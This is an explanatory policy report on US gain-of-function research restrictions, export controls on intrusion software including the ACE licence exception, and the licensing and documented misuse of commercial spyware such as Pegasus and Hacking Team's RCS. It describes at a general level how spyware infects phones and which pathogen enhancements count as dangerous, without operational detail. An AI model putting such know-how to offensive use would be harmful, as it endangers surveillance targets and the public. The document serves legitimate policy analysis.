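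The ban covers research that meets two conditions. First, the research must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of one. These outcomes include increasing a pathogen's ability to spread, making it resistant to useful drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might not recognise.

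Research in a less certain category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still receive funding after an outside review. The category covers work that experts would generally expect to have a "non-trivial" chance of producing one of the outcomes, but not work where such an outcome is possible but highly unlikely. This standard is vague, but it gives officials more guidance than the 2017 framework did.

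The new test is much wider than the 2017 framework, as tuberculosis research shows. A laboratory may expose the bacteria to a new drug and study the survivors to find out how quickly resistance develops. Resistance is one of the seven outcomes, so the experiment seems to meet the first part of the definition. The second part depends on how likely the resistant strain is to escape and whether other drugs would still treat it. A cautious scientist would probably send the project for review. It would have been an unlikely candidate for review under the 2017 framework, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and the framework's definition did not include resistance.

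#### Vaccines and other countermeasures

The policy has no section like II.C. It still permits the development of countermeasures against bioterrorism, but under a footnote to the ban, reviewers should count a contribution to countermeasures as a benefit and weigh it against the possible harm. Vaccine work is therefore no longer exempt from review simply because it is labeled as vaccine work, which is close to what the advisory board wanted. Ordinary sampling and sequencing should not need an exemption.

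Weighing each case will be difficult because experts disagree about the benefits. Of eight experts GAO interviewed, four said that gain-of-function research of concern had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. Seven agreed that it had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental. A reviewer can therefore find expert support for either view of an experiment's benefits. This may be why Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expects a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research, as 虎嗅网 reported. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

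#### Who decides now

The researcher still makes the first decision and must attest to it in writing. If the work might be covered, the researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee members must have no conflict of interest, but working with the researcher on the analysis limits their independence. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.

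The funding agency then reads the attestations for every proposal it is considering and looks for dangerous work that researchers missed. If it wants to fund a proposal that may involve such work, it requests a full assessment and sends it to the Independent Third-Party Review Body, a single board for the whole government. The board should include specialists in medicine, ethics, law enforcement and several other fields, and must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The board is meant to correct the weakness of the 2017 system, in which the funder decided what outsiders would see. The funding agency still makes the final decision, but it cannot lawfully fund work that meets the definition of dangerous research.

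The policy does not require the board to audit any of the projects that researchers declare harmless. Even at the maximum rate of 25% a year, random audits would miss about three-quarters of false declarations. The agency's own check might catch some of them if the proposal describes the risky experiment clearly.

The policy also uses the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. Funding recipients must confirm that their compliance is "material", in the Act's sense, to the government's decision to pay them. Under the Act, an institution that knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss. A laboratory employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Such lawsuits may deter false attestations more than the audits do, because colleagues know what happens in a laboratory. They may also make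 honest universities overcautious, since a disputed judgement could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

#### Urgent and security research

The 2014 pause let agency heads exempt urgent projects, but the new policy only lets them request a faster review. This expedited review is available for research that is critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency. Before requesting it, agency heads must consult the director of OSTP and the president's national security adviser. The board should finish its review within 30 days instead of the usual 90, or sooner if a security need is pressing.

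Approval through this route does not override other laws or policies, so it does not appear to exempt anyone from the ban. But the board will have little time to question an agency's claim about national security, and it may omit sensitive details from its public report. Officials could therefore apply the category too broadly without many people noticing.

#### Research outside federal funding

According to the policy, extending the ban beyond federally funded work would require a new law. Universities that receive any federal life-science funding must report risky work funded by others, but the policy does not forbid that work. It only encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar procedures, though ignoring this advice could count against them if they later apply for federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*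 lists options for Congress, including an independent federal reviewer and limits on where such research can take place.

### The exclusion for computational research

Because the 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, most scientists can use federal money to design a more dangerous virus on a computer, but not to make it. The 2024 policy also did not require oversight of such design work, but it encouraged institutions to watch for computer models that could help someone design dangerous agents.

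There are good reasons for this exclusion. Computer files cannot infect laboratory workers, and many designs would fail in the laboratory. Biologists also use the same methods to predict which mutations could defeat a vaccine or to design better antibodies. A rule covering every model of a pathogen would regulate a great deal of harmless work, most of which would never lead to an experiment.

However, the exclusion fits poorly with the rest of the policy, which requires researchers to consider "informational" risks and counts an information hazard among the serious harms research could cause. A computer scientist could publish a design, and a laboratory with no federal funding could then make it without breaking the policy. The export of PGP as a book relied on a similar division of labour. Making a virus is much harder than scanning a book, so controlling the laboratory stage is still useful.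 The exclusion will become harder to defend as designs grow more reliable and laboratory work gets easier.

OSTP is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence, but the policy gives the group no power to stop a project. Some AI companies themselves restrict access to their biological tools.

### What agencies had done by December 2026

The policy's deadlines run from its date of 20 July. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own committees.

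The review body does not appear to be operating yet. In early December, HHS still described it in the future tense and listed no reviews under the new policy. The department planned for a federally funded research and development centre (an outside organisation that works for the government under a long-term contract) to run it, and promised further details later.

On 28 July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that projects already flagged would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. NIH does not appear to have issued them by early December. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, is about a separate draft policy on laboratory safety. That policy would extend existing rules on genetic engineering to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

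The suspensions will end only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review process exists, so every missed deadline prolongs them. Some projects have waited since mid-2025 to learn whether the ban covers them. Under the encryption rules of 2000, a company could start selling to private buyers after 30 days if officials had not responded. This default gave officials a reason to answer, though it would be reckless for an experiment that might start a pandemic. Under the pathogen policy, even a low-risk tuberculosis project has no date on which it can resume if the government does not act.

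## Exemptions for defenders in hacking-tool export controls

Pathogen rules exempted some useful research from the beginning, but the first international export controls on hacking tools had no exemption for people who find and fix security flaws. Governments agreed on the controls in 2013 and added an exemption four years later.

Britain and France negotiated the controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement after the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The members added two kinds of product to their common list. One is equipment that taps the main network of a city or country, searches the traffic for personal information and maps who knows whom. This entry covers only items that do all of these things, and it caused relatively little argument.

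The other entry concerns intrusion software, which the members defined as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems, equipment and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (technical know-how) for developing intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself, because malware crosses borders without anyone's permission and antivirus companies need to receive samples of it from abroad. The control on platforms was fairly well targeted, since spyware companies sell such platforms to police and intelligence agencies, but the control on know-how covered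 many more people.

### The researcher and the foreign vendor

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a router made by a German company. To prove that the flaw is serious, she writes an exploit that takes control of the router. She emails the exploit to the manufacturer and explains how it gets past the router's protections and how she made it work every time.

Under the rule that the United States proposed in 2015, a researcher could have sent an exploit freely but would probably have needed a licence to send the explanation. The rule would have controlled information required for "developing, testing, refining, and evaluating" intrusion software, but not information about how to find a flaw or what caused it, according to government guidance quoted in a public comment by Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College.

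An ordinary bug report contains both. Bratus pointed out that manufacturers give low priority to flaws that existing protections already block. The reports they most need show that an attack works reliably despite those protections, and the rule controlled that information.

The researcher could have used the exemption for published information, but publishing everything would have revealed the flaw to criminals before the manufacturer could fix it. Researchers often can't publish anyway. Bratus's group, for example, needed a confidentiality agreement to get access to the electricity grid devices it studied.

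### The 2015 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (20 May 2015) would have required a licence to export the listed items anywhere except Canada. It would have withdrawn the mass-market exception and licence exception ENC, which exporters had used for many of these products because they contained encryption. The only licence exception left would have been part of the one for governments, mainly covering exports to or on behalf of the US government.

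BIS said it would look favourably on some applications, including those to export to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, commercial partners in certain friendly countries, and the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would presume against approving anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an attacker's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which no fix exists yet. Applicants would also have had to hand over parts of their source code if BIS asked.

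BIS expected to issue broad licences to make up for the missing exceptions. This might have worked for a large security company with export lawyers, but it would have done little for an independent researcher who had found one flaw and wanted to report it that week.

BIS admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect business, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments, and the Federal Register (2022) sorts the objections into three groups. Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, many expected a heavy licensing burden on legitimate transactions, and many warned that the control on know-how could cripple research.

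Bratus gave some of the most specific examples. Antivirus companies run captured malware in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can watch what it does. A sandbox is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software, so it fell within the wording. Some tools for rescuing victims did too. Cisco had recently released an exploit that broke into the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover the key to the victim's files. The exploit itself needed no licence, but a tool built to deliver such exploits could have needed one. The rules on showing technology to foreigners inside the United States would also have affected Bratus's laboratory, because many of his graduate students came from abroad.

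Bratus had an interest in the outcome, as did Symantec and FireEye, two security companies that objected. But some opponents of the spyware trade had similar doubts. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* found that the text lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research. The group had campaigned to restrict exports of surveillance tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

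### Renegotiation and the 2017 exclusions

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. It could have added American exemptions to a new draft, but much of the trouble came from the Wassenaar wording, which other countries were also adopting. The European Union had added intrusion software to its control list in 2015. In March 2016, after criticism from a House committee, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed altogether.

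The American delegation added technical experts from the security industry, but in December 2016 it failed to persuade the other 40 Wassenaar members to accept even narrower wording. Members of Congress from both parties urged the new Trump administration to keep trying. A year later the Wassenaar members agreed to a compromise. Katie Moussouris, a security professional who advised the delegation, welcomed it as a fix for the problems the industry had raised.

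The members changed the controls on platforms to refer to "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating or communicating with it, so a sandbox that only observes malware should fall outside those controls. They also excluded software that only installs updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

The third change exempted know-how that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) gives the definitions that the United States later adopted from Wassenaar:

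- Vulnerability disclosure is the process of identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to people or organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, for the purpose of resolving it.
- Cyber incident response is the process of exchanging necessary information about a cybersecurity incident with people or organisations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation, in order to address the incident.

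Under both definitions, the recipient must be responsible for the repair, and the exchange must be meant to bring it about. The condition on the recipient makes the purpose test easier to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* lists some people who may qualify, including network administrators, software developers, emergency response teams and organisers of bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws.

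The exclusion also leaves out some defenders. Two researchers who compare exploitation methods without a particular flaw to repair do not meet either definition. The Wassenaar members also added a note preserving governments' right to check compliance, so a researcher who relies on the exclusion may have to explain the exchange later.

### How the ACE exception works

The United States took almost four more years to put the compromise into its own rules. BIS published an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, and a final rule on 26 May 2022. These rules added the listed items to the Commerce Control List and created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE.

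ACE was necessary because the 2017 exclusions for disclosure and incident response covered only know-how. Someone responding to an attack may also need to send a colleague software or equipment, which stayed under control. An exporter can work through the current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, in five steps:

1. Check whether the item is a "cybersecurity item". This covers the platforms, the know-how and the network surveillance equipment. It does not cover published software, exploits themselves, or scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them. If a product has working encryption, the encryption rules usually apply instead.
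2. Check the destination. ACE never covers countries under the strictest sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea.
3. Find out whether the recipient is a government body or is acting for one. ACE does not cover governments in Country Group D, a long list of countries that raise security or weapons-proliferation concerns or are under arms embargoes, apart from two narrow exceptions. It does cover most other governments.
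4. If the recipient is private, check whether it is in one of the Group D countries listed for national security reasons or an arms embargo, such as China. If so, the exporter can use ACE only for a favoured user, for vulnerability disclosure or for incident response. Favoured users are subsidiaries of American companies, financial firms, insurers and civilian medical institutions. They can receive hacking tools but not network surveillance equipment.
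5. Consider how the recipient will use the item. ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use it to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system without permission from whoever owns, operates or administers it.

The favoured users are largely the groups that officials trusted with strong encryption in 1998, but the reasons for favouring them are less obvious this time. Banks qualified for encryption because they kept records that investigators could obtain, but this doesn't make them less likely to misuse a hacking tool. Officials may have included banks and hospitals because they saw them as common targets that need to test their defences.

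The fourth step has a separate exemption for sharing controlled items with foreigners inside the United States. A professor can therefore explain an unpublished exploitation method to a Chinese graduate student without a licence, as long as the student is not acting for the Chinese government. This removes most of the difficulty Bratus described for his laboratory, although students from Iran remain excluded.

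#### An export that ACE allows

An American company wants to sell a testing program to a hospital in Shanghai. The program launches exploits against the hospital's own network to see which ones succeed, and it contains no encryption. The program is a cybersecurity item because it commands intrusion software. China is not under the strictest sanctions, so the sale passes the second step.

Even if the city owns the hospital, it isn't a government user, because the definition excludes favoured users, which include civilian medical institutions. The fourth step restricts private buyers in China, but the hospital passes as a favoured user. Its managers have authorised the tests, and the company has no reason to expect any other use. The company can therefore send the program without a licence.

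The company would need a licence to sell to a Shanghai airport in which the city owned a 25% voting stake, because the rule counts partly state-owned transport hubs and utilities as government users. Selling to a shipyard with no government connection would also require a licence under the fourth step, unless the shipyard needed the program to fix a flaw or respond to an attack.

#### An export that ACE does not allow

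A harder case in BIS's guidance involves an American security professional who has agreed to train the staff who respond to cyberattacks at a corporate partner's headquarters, in a country listed for national security reasons. The training includes controlled software and know-how. ACE covers the partner's staff, since they are private users and the training is for incident response.

The partner then mentions that it has invited a few government officials, who may bring the government's technical advisers. The officials fail the third step, and so do the advisers, because they act on the government's behalf. The trainer needs a licence to give either group the controlled material. BIS would have to review the training first, but the licence requirement does not make it illegal. The purpose of the session has not changed, and the officials may only want to protect their own networks. But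 the same training could help them attack others, and the trainer has no good way to tell which they intend.

#### The vendor case under the new rules

The researcher in Boston no longer needs a licence. BIS says in its guidance on a nearly identical case that neither the exploit nor the accompanying know-how is controlled when a researcher shares them privately with a foreign vendor so that the vendor can fix the flaw. The exclusion for know-how applies even if the vendor belongs to a foreign government.

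ACE is narrower for software. If the vendor were a state-owned telecoms company in China, the researcher would need a licence to also send the tool she used to deliver the exploit, even though the company only wanted to repair its equipment. This distinction makes some sense because a finished tool is easier to misuse than an explanation, but it could delay a repair.

Neither provision controls what the vendor does next. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. A researcher who tells such a vendor about a flaw can therefore comply with the American exclusion and still give the Chinese government early notice of it, before it is repaired. Requiring a licence would not necessarily be better, because the vendor's customers, including those in the United States, would remain exposed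 while officials considered the application.

### The 2022 amendments

The final rule narrowed one of the exceptions for governments in Group D. These exceptions apply only to Group D countries that also appear on a separate list of friendlier states. In 2022 those countries were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, according to *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for “Cybersecurity Items”* (2022), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

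The change concerned "digital artifacts", which are traces of an attack, such as malicious software found on a hacked computer. The interim rule had accidentally allowed exporters to send artifacts to anyone in the three countries, and any cybersecurity item to their police and courts. BIS corrected this so that police and judicial bodies can receive only artifacts, only for investigations or prosecutions, and only if the attack involved a favoured user's systems.

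If hackers rob a bank in Taiwan, for example, ACE allows an American security company to send the malware's traces to Taiwanese police. ACE generally doesn't allow this if the victim is a chip manufacturer, unless the manufacturer is a subsidiary of an American company. There is no obvious reason why the victim's line of business should matter to the police. The security company could still send the traces to Taiwan's national incident response team, which can receive any cybersecurity item to respond to an attack.

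The other amendment closed a loophole in licence exception ENC. A product with working encryption falls under the encryption rules, so a seller could have added encryption to a hacking tool and exported it under ENC, which lacked ACE's limit on unauthorised use. BIS added the same limit to ENC for tools that defeat encryption, penetrate networks, or automatically find and respond to weaknesses. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes the change as part of a continuing effort to strengthen controls on cybersecurity products.

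According to BIS, commercial testing tools often include encryption or functions such as password cracking, so many of them never needed ACE. The loophole was therefore potentially larger than ACE itself. ACE matters more for tools without these features, and for source code and know-how that companies export separately. Without the new limit in ENC, much of the market would have been outside the ban on unauthorised use.

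### Complaints about complexity

BIS received only 12 comments on the interim rule, compared with almost 300 in 2015. This suggests the 2017 changes and ACE had removed most of the opposition. Several commenters still thought people would struggle to understand the rule, and some found its double negatives confusing. BIS reorganised the text and promised more guidance.

One company objected that exporters would have to find out whether a researcher worked for a government before talking to him, and expected this to discourage cooperation across borders. BIS kept the requirement. Without it, a government that could not receive a tool directly could hire someone to obtain it. This is a good reason for the rule, but the exporter must discover a relationship that the researcher and the government may both want to hide.

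Other commenters wanted the definitions of disclosure and incident response to cover routine sharing among researchers and work to prevent attacks. BIS refused, saying that much of what they described was never controlled. Nobody needs a licence to warn that a product has a flaw or to describe a criminal group's methods. However, unpublished know-how for developing intrusion software is still controlled, and a researcher may not know when a conversation has begun to include it.

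BIS estimated that the new controls would lead to 170 licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520, based on about half an hour per form at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and BIS replied that nobody had supplied a better figure. But the estimate leaves out the time companies spend working out whether they need a licence, and the cost of waiting for one. BIS had no export records for the new types of item, so it relied on general trade statistics. It expected ACE to cover about 1,010 shipments of these items a year and another 50 to need licences.

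Arnold & Porter did not expect the final rule to affect most companies' daily business, because ACE covers so many exports. But it warned of "costly delays" for companies that had just been attacked. They would be working through the rule when an engineer may need to send a tool abroad within the hour.

In August 2026, ACE's first paragraph still cited paragraph (c)(4) for the limit on unauthorised use, although the 2022 rewrite had put that limit in (c)(5) and (c)(4) now deals with private buyers. BIS's guidance also uses the old numbering. A lawyer would notice quickly, but the security staff who are supposed to be able to decide for themselves whether ACE applies might not.

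Exporters can use ACE without submitting anything to BIS, and ACE excludes exports for unauthorised use only if the exporter knew or had reason to know of that use. These rules make it difficult to catch a seller who asks few questions. BIS refused to issue special guidelines on this point and referred exporters to its general advice on knowing their customers.

### Changes since 2022

BIS did not amend the text of ACE between May 2022 and early August 2026, but ACE's scope can change when BIS moves a country between groups. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (July 2026) reported that more provisions of ACE would become available for the United Arab Emirates. Government bodies there probably gain the most, because ACE restricts exports to governments in many more countries than exports to private buyers. An exporter would still have to consider whether an Emirati agency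 planned to use a tool on people's devices without permission.

In November, Powers (2026) wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was emphasising enforcement of export controls and engaging less with industry. This combination could be difficult for users of ACE, who depend on official guidance to interpret the definitions. Small security firms are the least able to pay a lawyer instead.

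ACE also applies only to exports. Under BIS's guidance, an American who runs a testing program on a server in the United States for a client abroad has not exported the program. People can likewise use an AI model without receiving a copy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models over security risks (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). It lifted the restrictions by the end of the month after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

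## Spyware licensed for use against crime and terrorism

American rules on hacking tools are strictest for government buyers, and makers of commercial spyware sell almost entirely to governments. Exporting states license these sales on the understanding that police and intelligence agencies will use the spyware only against terrorism and serious crime. The spyware takes over a phone or computer remotely, copies its messages and files, and can switch on the microphone. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 connected entities in this market across 42 countries. The two best-documented sellers are NSO Group, an Israeli company that makes Pegasus, and Hacking Team, a Milan company that made Remote Control System (RCS).

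### From the application to the target

Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies its control lists, as BIS's *Israel Export Control Information* explains. A company such as NSO needs a licence from the defence ministry's export control agency to market its product abroad, and a separate export licence to deliver it. Before the agency issues the export licence, the buyer's government must sign an end-use declaration, a written promise about how it will use the system.

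After delivery, an operator at the buyer's agency chooses a phone number. Pegasus may send the phone a link that the owner has to tap, or use a "zero-click" exploit, which works without any action by the owner. The phone's data then travels through relay servers to the agency, and the owner usually notices nothing. The licensing officials have the signed promise, but they do not normally see the numbers that operators enter.

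It is disputed whether the seller can see the targets. NSO has long maintained that only its clients operate Pegasus and that its staff cannot see what the system collects. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports that Tusk alleged in a post on 2 December 2026 that NSO "had full access" to what the previous Polish government had gathered with Pegasus. Tusk, who was among the targets, offered no evidence in the post. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the delivery and relay servers and monitoring customers' systems, which is less access than reading the messages. Amnesty had earlier found evidence that another spyware company, Intellexa, could connect remotely to its customers' systems.

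Neither the seller nor the government customer has much reason to want the seller to know more about the targets. A seller that knew who they were would find it harder to deny responsibility for abuses, and few intelligence agencies would want a foreign company to know whom they were watching.

### How investigators traced the misuse

On 20 December 2013, someone sent three infected files to two employees of Ethiopian Satellite Television (ESAT), a station run by Ethiopians abroad, partly from Virginia, that often criticises the Ethiopian government. *Hacking Team and the Targeting of Ethiopian Journalists* (2014), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traced the files to Hacking Team, the maker of the spyware RCS. One file was a program disguised as a PDF. When run, it contacted a server in Germany, which returned a certificate that listed its issuer as "RCS Certification Authority"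 and "HT srl". Old internet scans showed certificates from the same issuer on two servers registered with the address and phone number on Hacking Team's website. The files also fitted a pattern that the lab had found in other copies of RCS.

This method identifies the product but not the operator. The lab inferred that a government was responsible because Hacking Team sold only to governments, and it suspected Ethiopia because of who the victims were. Outsiders learned much more in July 2015, when hackers published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails and documents. Hacking Team then acknowledged that Ethiopia had been a client.

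Hacking Team's stated safeguards went beyond what the law required. The company said that it did not sell to repressive regimes and that a board including outside engineers and lawyers could veto any sale. But Citizen Lab's *Hacking Team Reloaded* (2015) documented that the attacker who had targeted ESAT tried again in November and December 2014, apparently with updated spyware. The company told Human Rights Watch that the facts were difficult to establish because it did not operate its clients' systems. Hacking Team (2015) later called its investigation "somewhat inconclusive" but said that it had suspended support for the Ethiopian client in 2014 and ended the relationship early in 2015. The last attack in Citizen Lab's report was on 19 December 2014, so the suspension either came very late in the year or did not stop the client.

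Pegasus came to light in 2016, when Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, sent Citizen Lab suspicious text messages he had received. Someone had already used RCS to read his email in 2012. In May 2019, NSO exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp could detect the attacks because they passed through its servers. Citizen Lab helped identify the victims and counted more than 100 activists, journalists and other members of civil society among them.

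The largest investigation, the Pegasus Project of July 2021, began with a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that its journalists believed were of interest to NSO's clients. NSO denied any connection to the list. Amnesty searched the records of 67 of the phones for program names and web addresses it had already linked to Pegasus, and found traces of an infection or an attempt on 37. This evidence is much stronger than the list, but 37 out of 67 is not an estimate of how often clients misuse Pegasus, because Amnesty could examine only phones whose owners agreed, and many phones keep too few records to show an old infection.

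The fullest figures for any buyer come from Poland, where a new government took over the files. Its justice minister reported in 2024 that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some were presumably suspects in ordinary criminal cases, but others were opposition politicians. The current minister, Waldemar Żurek, says that Bogdan Święczkowski, the former national prosecutor, requested surveillance of the lawyer Roman Giertych and received weekly reports on his conversations, including some protected by lawyer-client privilege. On 1 December 2026, prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus.

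The misuse continues. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab found with "high probability" that someone hacked a Serbian student activist's phone with Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026. The investigation began because Apple had warned the targets, but investigators could not identify the operator. NSO says that its products are for fighting crime and terrorism and that it stops any abuse it discovers. In 2021 it said it had ended several contracts with agencies that misused its products, Arab News reported.

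### Changes to licensing in Italy, Israel and the EU

Hacking Team's products were not yet on the EU's control list when the ESAT attacks began. In 2014, after a complaint from campaigners, the Italian economic ministry used a "catch-all" power, which lets a government require licences for unlisted goods, to make the company seek approval for every export. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* describes how the company appealed to senior officials it knew, warning that the requirement could destroy it. In April 2015, after the EU had added intrusion software to its list, the ministry gave the company a global licence instead.

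The licence let Hacking Team sell in 46 countries without further approval. They included Egypt and Ethiopia, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*, although Citizen Lab had published its second report on ESAT only a month earlier. The ministry left the licence in place after the leak in July. It withdrew it at the end of March 2016, two months after the murder in Cairo of Giulio Regeni, an Italian student whose body showed signs of torture. A junior minister cited changed political conditions in some of the destination countries, according to an Italian news report translated in Educational Software News' *Hacking Team* (2016).

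The withdrawal restored case-by-case approval but did not prohibit any sale. Hacking Team kept its approvals within the EU and told Motherboard that it expected to receive others. It later became Memento Labs. In October 2025 the security firm Kaspersky reported that attackers had probably used Memento's spyware against organisations in Russia and Belarus, according to The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems*. Kaspersky could not determine who commissioned the attacks.

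Israel tightened its rules in December 2021, days after reports that someone had used Pegasus to hack the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees in Uganda. The Jerusalem Post noted that the defence ministry had also just cut its list of eligible client states, from 102 to 37 according to the newspaper *Calcalist*. The new end-use declaration defines permitted uses more precisely. Under it, expressing an opinion or criticism "shall not, in and of itself, constitute a Terrorist Act" (Kogosowski 2021, *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy*). If a buyer violates the declaration, Israel can restrict the system or shut it down.

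The definitions still give governments wide discretion. Terrorism includes acts that seriously destabilise a country's political structures, and Kogosowski wondered whether some states might apply this to public criticism. The definition of serious crime may be the larger loophole. It covers any offence that carries six years or more in prison under the buyer's own law, and the wording that protects criticism is in the definition of terrorism. Thailand, for example, punishes insults to the monarchy with up to 15 years in prison. Israel does not publish its licences, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has refused a buyer or shut down a system under the 2021 terms.

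The EU's main change came in Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. It turned the kind of catch-all that Italy had used into a specific power over cyber-surveillance items, meaning products specially designed to monitor people covertly by extracting or analysing their data. A national authority can require a licence to export an unlisted item that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter whose checks reveal such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The regulation also requires the EU to publish yearly figures on licence applications for these products.

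Each member state still decides which exports to license. The Greek government acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed exports of Intellexa's Predator spyware to Madagascar. It had done so after the regulation took effect. Sales between EU countries generally need no licence, so the regulation would do little to restrict an Italian company's sales to a Polish agency. The regulation remains in force in late 2026, and the European Commission has until September 2028 to evaluate it.

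### American restrictions on sellers and on federal agencies

In November 2021 the United States put the Israeli companies NSO and Candiru on its Entity List of foreign organisations that American exporters may not freely supply. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) said that foreign governments had used the two companies' spyware against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. Anyone sending NSO an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, cannot use any licence exception, and should expect a refusal. The listing makes it harder for NSO to buy American computers and software, but it does not stop other governments from buying Pegasus.

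NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). American investors bought the company in 2025 and appointed David Friedman, a former Trump administration official, as executive chairman. Critics quoted in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* see its latest transparency report as part of a campaign to get off the list. The government has already lifted financial sanctions on several people connected with Intellexa, a competitor, according to The Record.

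President Biden's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) restricted the government's own purchases of commercial spyware. Federal agencies may not use such spyware operationally if they determine that it poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by foreigners. Another government's use of any of the seller's spyware to intimidate journalists or dissidents counts as evidence of improper use, but agencies must also consider whether the seller cancelled the contracts involved. The order exempts testing, cybersecurity research and the development of countermeasures. Senior officials can also waive a prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) pointed out that the order does not cover state and local police or spyware that the government makes itself.

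The assessment under the order therefore covers the seller's record with all its customers, which is easier to check than one buyer's promise. But the agency that wants the spyware makes the assessment. In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract for Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli-founded company Paragon. ICE suspended the contract the next month for a review under the order and revived it in August 2025. By then, investigators knew that Paragon's customers had targeted about 90 journalists and members of civil society. Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy, one of the countries involved, which counted in its favour under the order.

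ICE (2026) told Congress that its use of an unnamed spyware tool posed no significant risk. Its acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote that he had certified this himself (Michigan Public, 2026). The order assigns that duty to six senior officials, including the Secretary of Homeland Security, of whom only the Attorney General may delegate it. Lyons was not one of the six, so his certification alone does not appear to meet the order's terms.

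Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that Paragon's sale to an American owner had let ICE get around the order. The change of owner may reduce worries about foreign control, but the test for improper use applies to American sellers too. In May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE no longer had a relationship with Paragon, and a procurement notice showed that the contract had closed in January, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Two months later Senator Gary Peters, a member of the Senate's homeland security committee, was still asking whether ICE had used Graphite and against whom, in a letter published by the committee, HSGAC (2026). His staff had first requested a briefing in December 2025. The order remains in force, but Peters had not been able to find out how ICE had applied it.

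### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for breaking into its service, so it did not have to show that NSO's clients had chosen the wrong targets. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found that NSO had violated federal and Californian computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* that a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages in May 2025, and that Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, or nine times the compensation. She also prohibited NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users again and ordered it to destroy the code it had used to target them.

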